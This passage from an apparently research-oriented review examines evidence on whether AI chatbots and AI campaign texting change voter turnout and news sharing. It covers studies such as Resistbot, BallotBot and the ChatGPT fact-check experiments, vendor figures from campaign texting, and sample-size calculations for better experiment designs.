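The closest evidence comes from an older study, Mann's (2020) *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, which analyzed a reminder that the political chatbot Resistbot sent its users before a 2019 election. The reminder gave the location and opening hours of their polling place, and it raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Resistbot's users had already chosen to use a political service, so they were unusually interested in politics. The reminder also only gave practical information, so its effect is weak evidence of what a persuasive conversation would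 do.

Experiments with newer chatbots have relied on what people say about voting:

- *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that a chatbot raised the stated intention to vote among 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas.
- Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters access to BallotBot, an AI guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and others an ordinary digital guide. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions, but had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or how.
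- The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* is a trial of an election chatbot in one Maryland county during the 2026 midterms. Its planned outcomes include trust, knowledge and likelihood of voting.

The first two results are compatible because BallotBot was tested against another source of the same information, and a stated intention to vote is easier to raise than reported turnout. Either team could have learned more from voter records if participants had agreed to be matched to them. Without adjusting for past turnout, though, a sample of about 2,500 could detect only changes of about 5.6 percentage points or more.

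### What campaign vendors report

Companies that sell AI texting have much larger samples, but their figures mostly measure replies rather than votes. A growing number of campaigns tried AI texting in the midterms, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts sent AI-assisted messages supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, to more than 1.1 million undecided voters. The group told reporters that over 10,000 of them, about 0.9%, had answered (Wisconsin Public Radio, *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Taylor won easily, but nobody reported a comparison group that received no messages, so the victory is not evidence that the chatbot worked.

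The numbers can also be hard to reconcile. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political claims that 5% to 10% of people respond. He also claims 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, a rate of about 1%. Both claims can be true if each person received several texts, or if the firm counts a reply such as "stop" as a response but not as a conversation.

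A low reply rate makes the usual kind of experiment nearly impossible. If a conversation raised turnout by 5 percentage points among the 0.9% of people who reply, turnout across the whole list would rise by only 0.045 points. Detecting that rise would take about 19 million people per group, more than three times the population of Wisconsin.

A better design randomizes people after they reply, so that half talk with the persuasive chatbot and half with a neutral one. With 5,000 people in each half, the Wisconsin campaign could have detected a turnout effect as small as 2.8 points. It could also have kept half of its 1.1 million voters off the list at first to measure the effect of being texted at all, and detected an effect as small as about 0.27 points. Such data may be rare because a campaign that wants to win has little reason to leave half of its voters alone.

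People's dislike of AI outreach could matter too. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described possible campaign contacts to 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons. People judged contact by an AI less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than contact by a human, and said it would make them trust the organization less. These are again stated reactions to a hypothetical conversation. An experiment with a group that receives no texts would show whether the messages put off any of the 99% who never answer.

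### Willingness to share and real posts

Research on sharing has the same gap between what people say and what they do. Participants usually see a headline and say whether they would share it. Their answer has no consequences for them, and nothing is posted for their friends to see. Even the mock posts in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues never reached an audience.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people political headlines with or without a fact-check by ChatGPT. They measured discernment, meaning how much more likely people were to believe, or be willing to share, true headlines than false ones. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve discernment in either belief or sharing. Human fact-checks improved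 both.

The average combined opposite effects. People were more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled correctly, but they believed true headlines less when it wrongly called them false. Among participants who could choose whether to see the fact-checks, those who looked were more willing to share both true and false headlines, perhaps because people who look up a headline are already more interested in sharing it.

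Stated willingness to share predicts real sharing to some extent. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys correlates with actual sharing on Twitter*, compared survey answers about 67 political news articles with how often Twitter users had shared them. The correlation was 0.44 (95% interval roughly 0.22 to 0.61). This supports using surveys to guess which headlines will spread. But the survey participants and the Twitter users were different people, so the result does not show that a conversation which lowers someone's stated willingness to share will change what that person posts.

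Researchers can observe posts directly. For *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues privately messaged more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites, and asked them to judge the accuracy of a single headline. Afterwards, the users shared news from somewhat more reliable sources. The experiment involved no AI, but in a similar one researchers could randomly assign some people to talk with a chatbot and record what all participants post in the following weeks.

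The main obstacle would again be sample size, because most people seldom post about politics. If 2% of the control group shared a political link in a given week and the conversation raised that to 3%, a study would need about 3,800 people in each group to detect the difference, all of whom had agreed to let researchers see their accounts.
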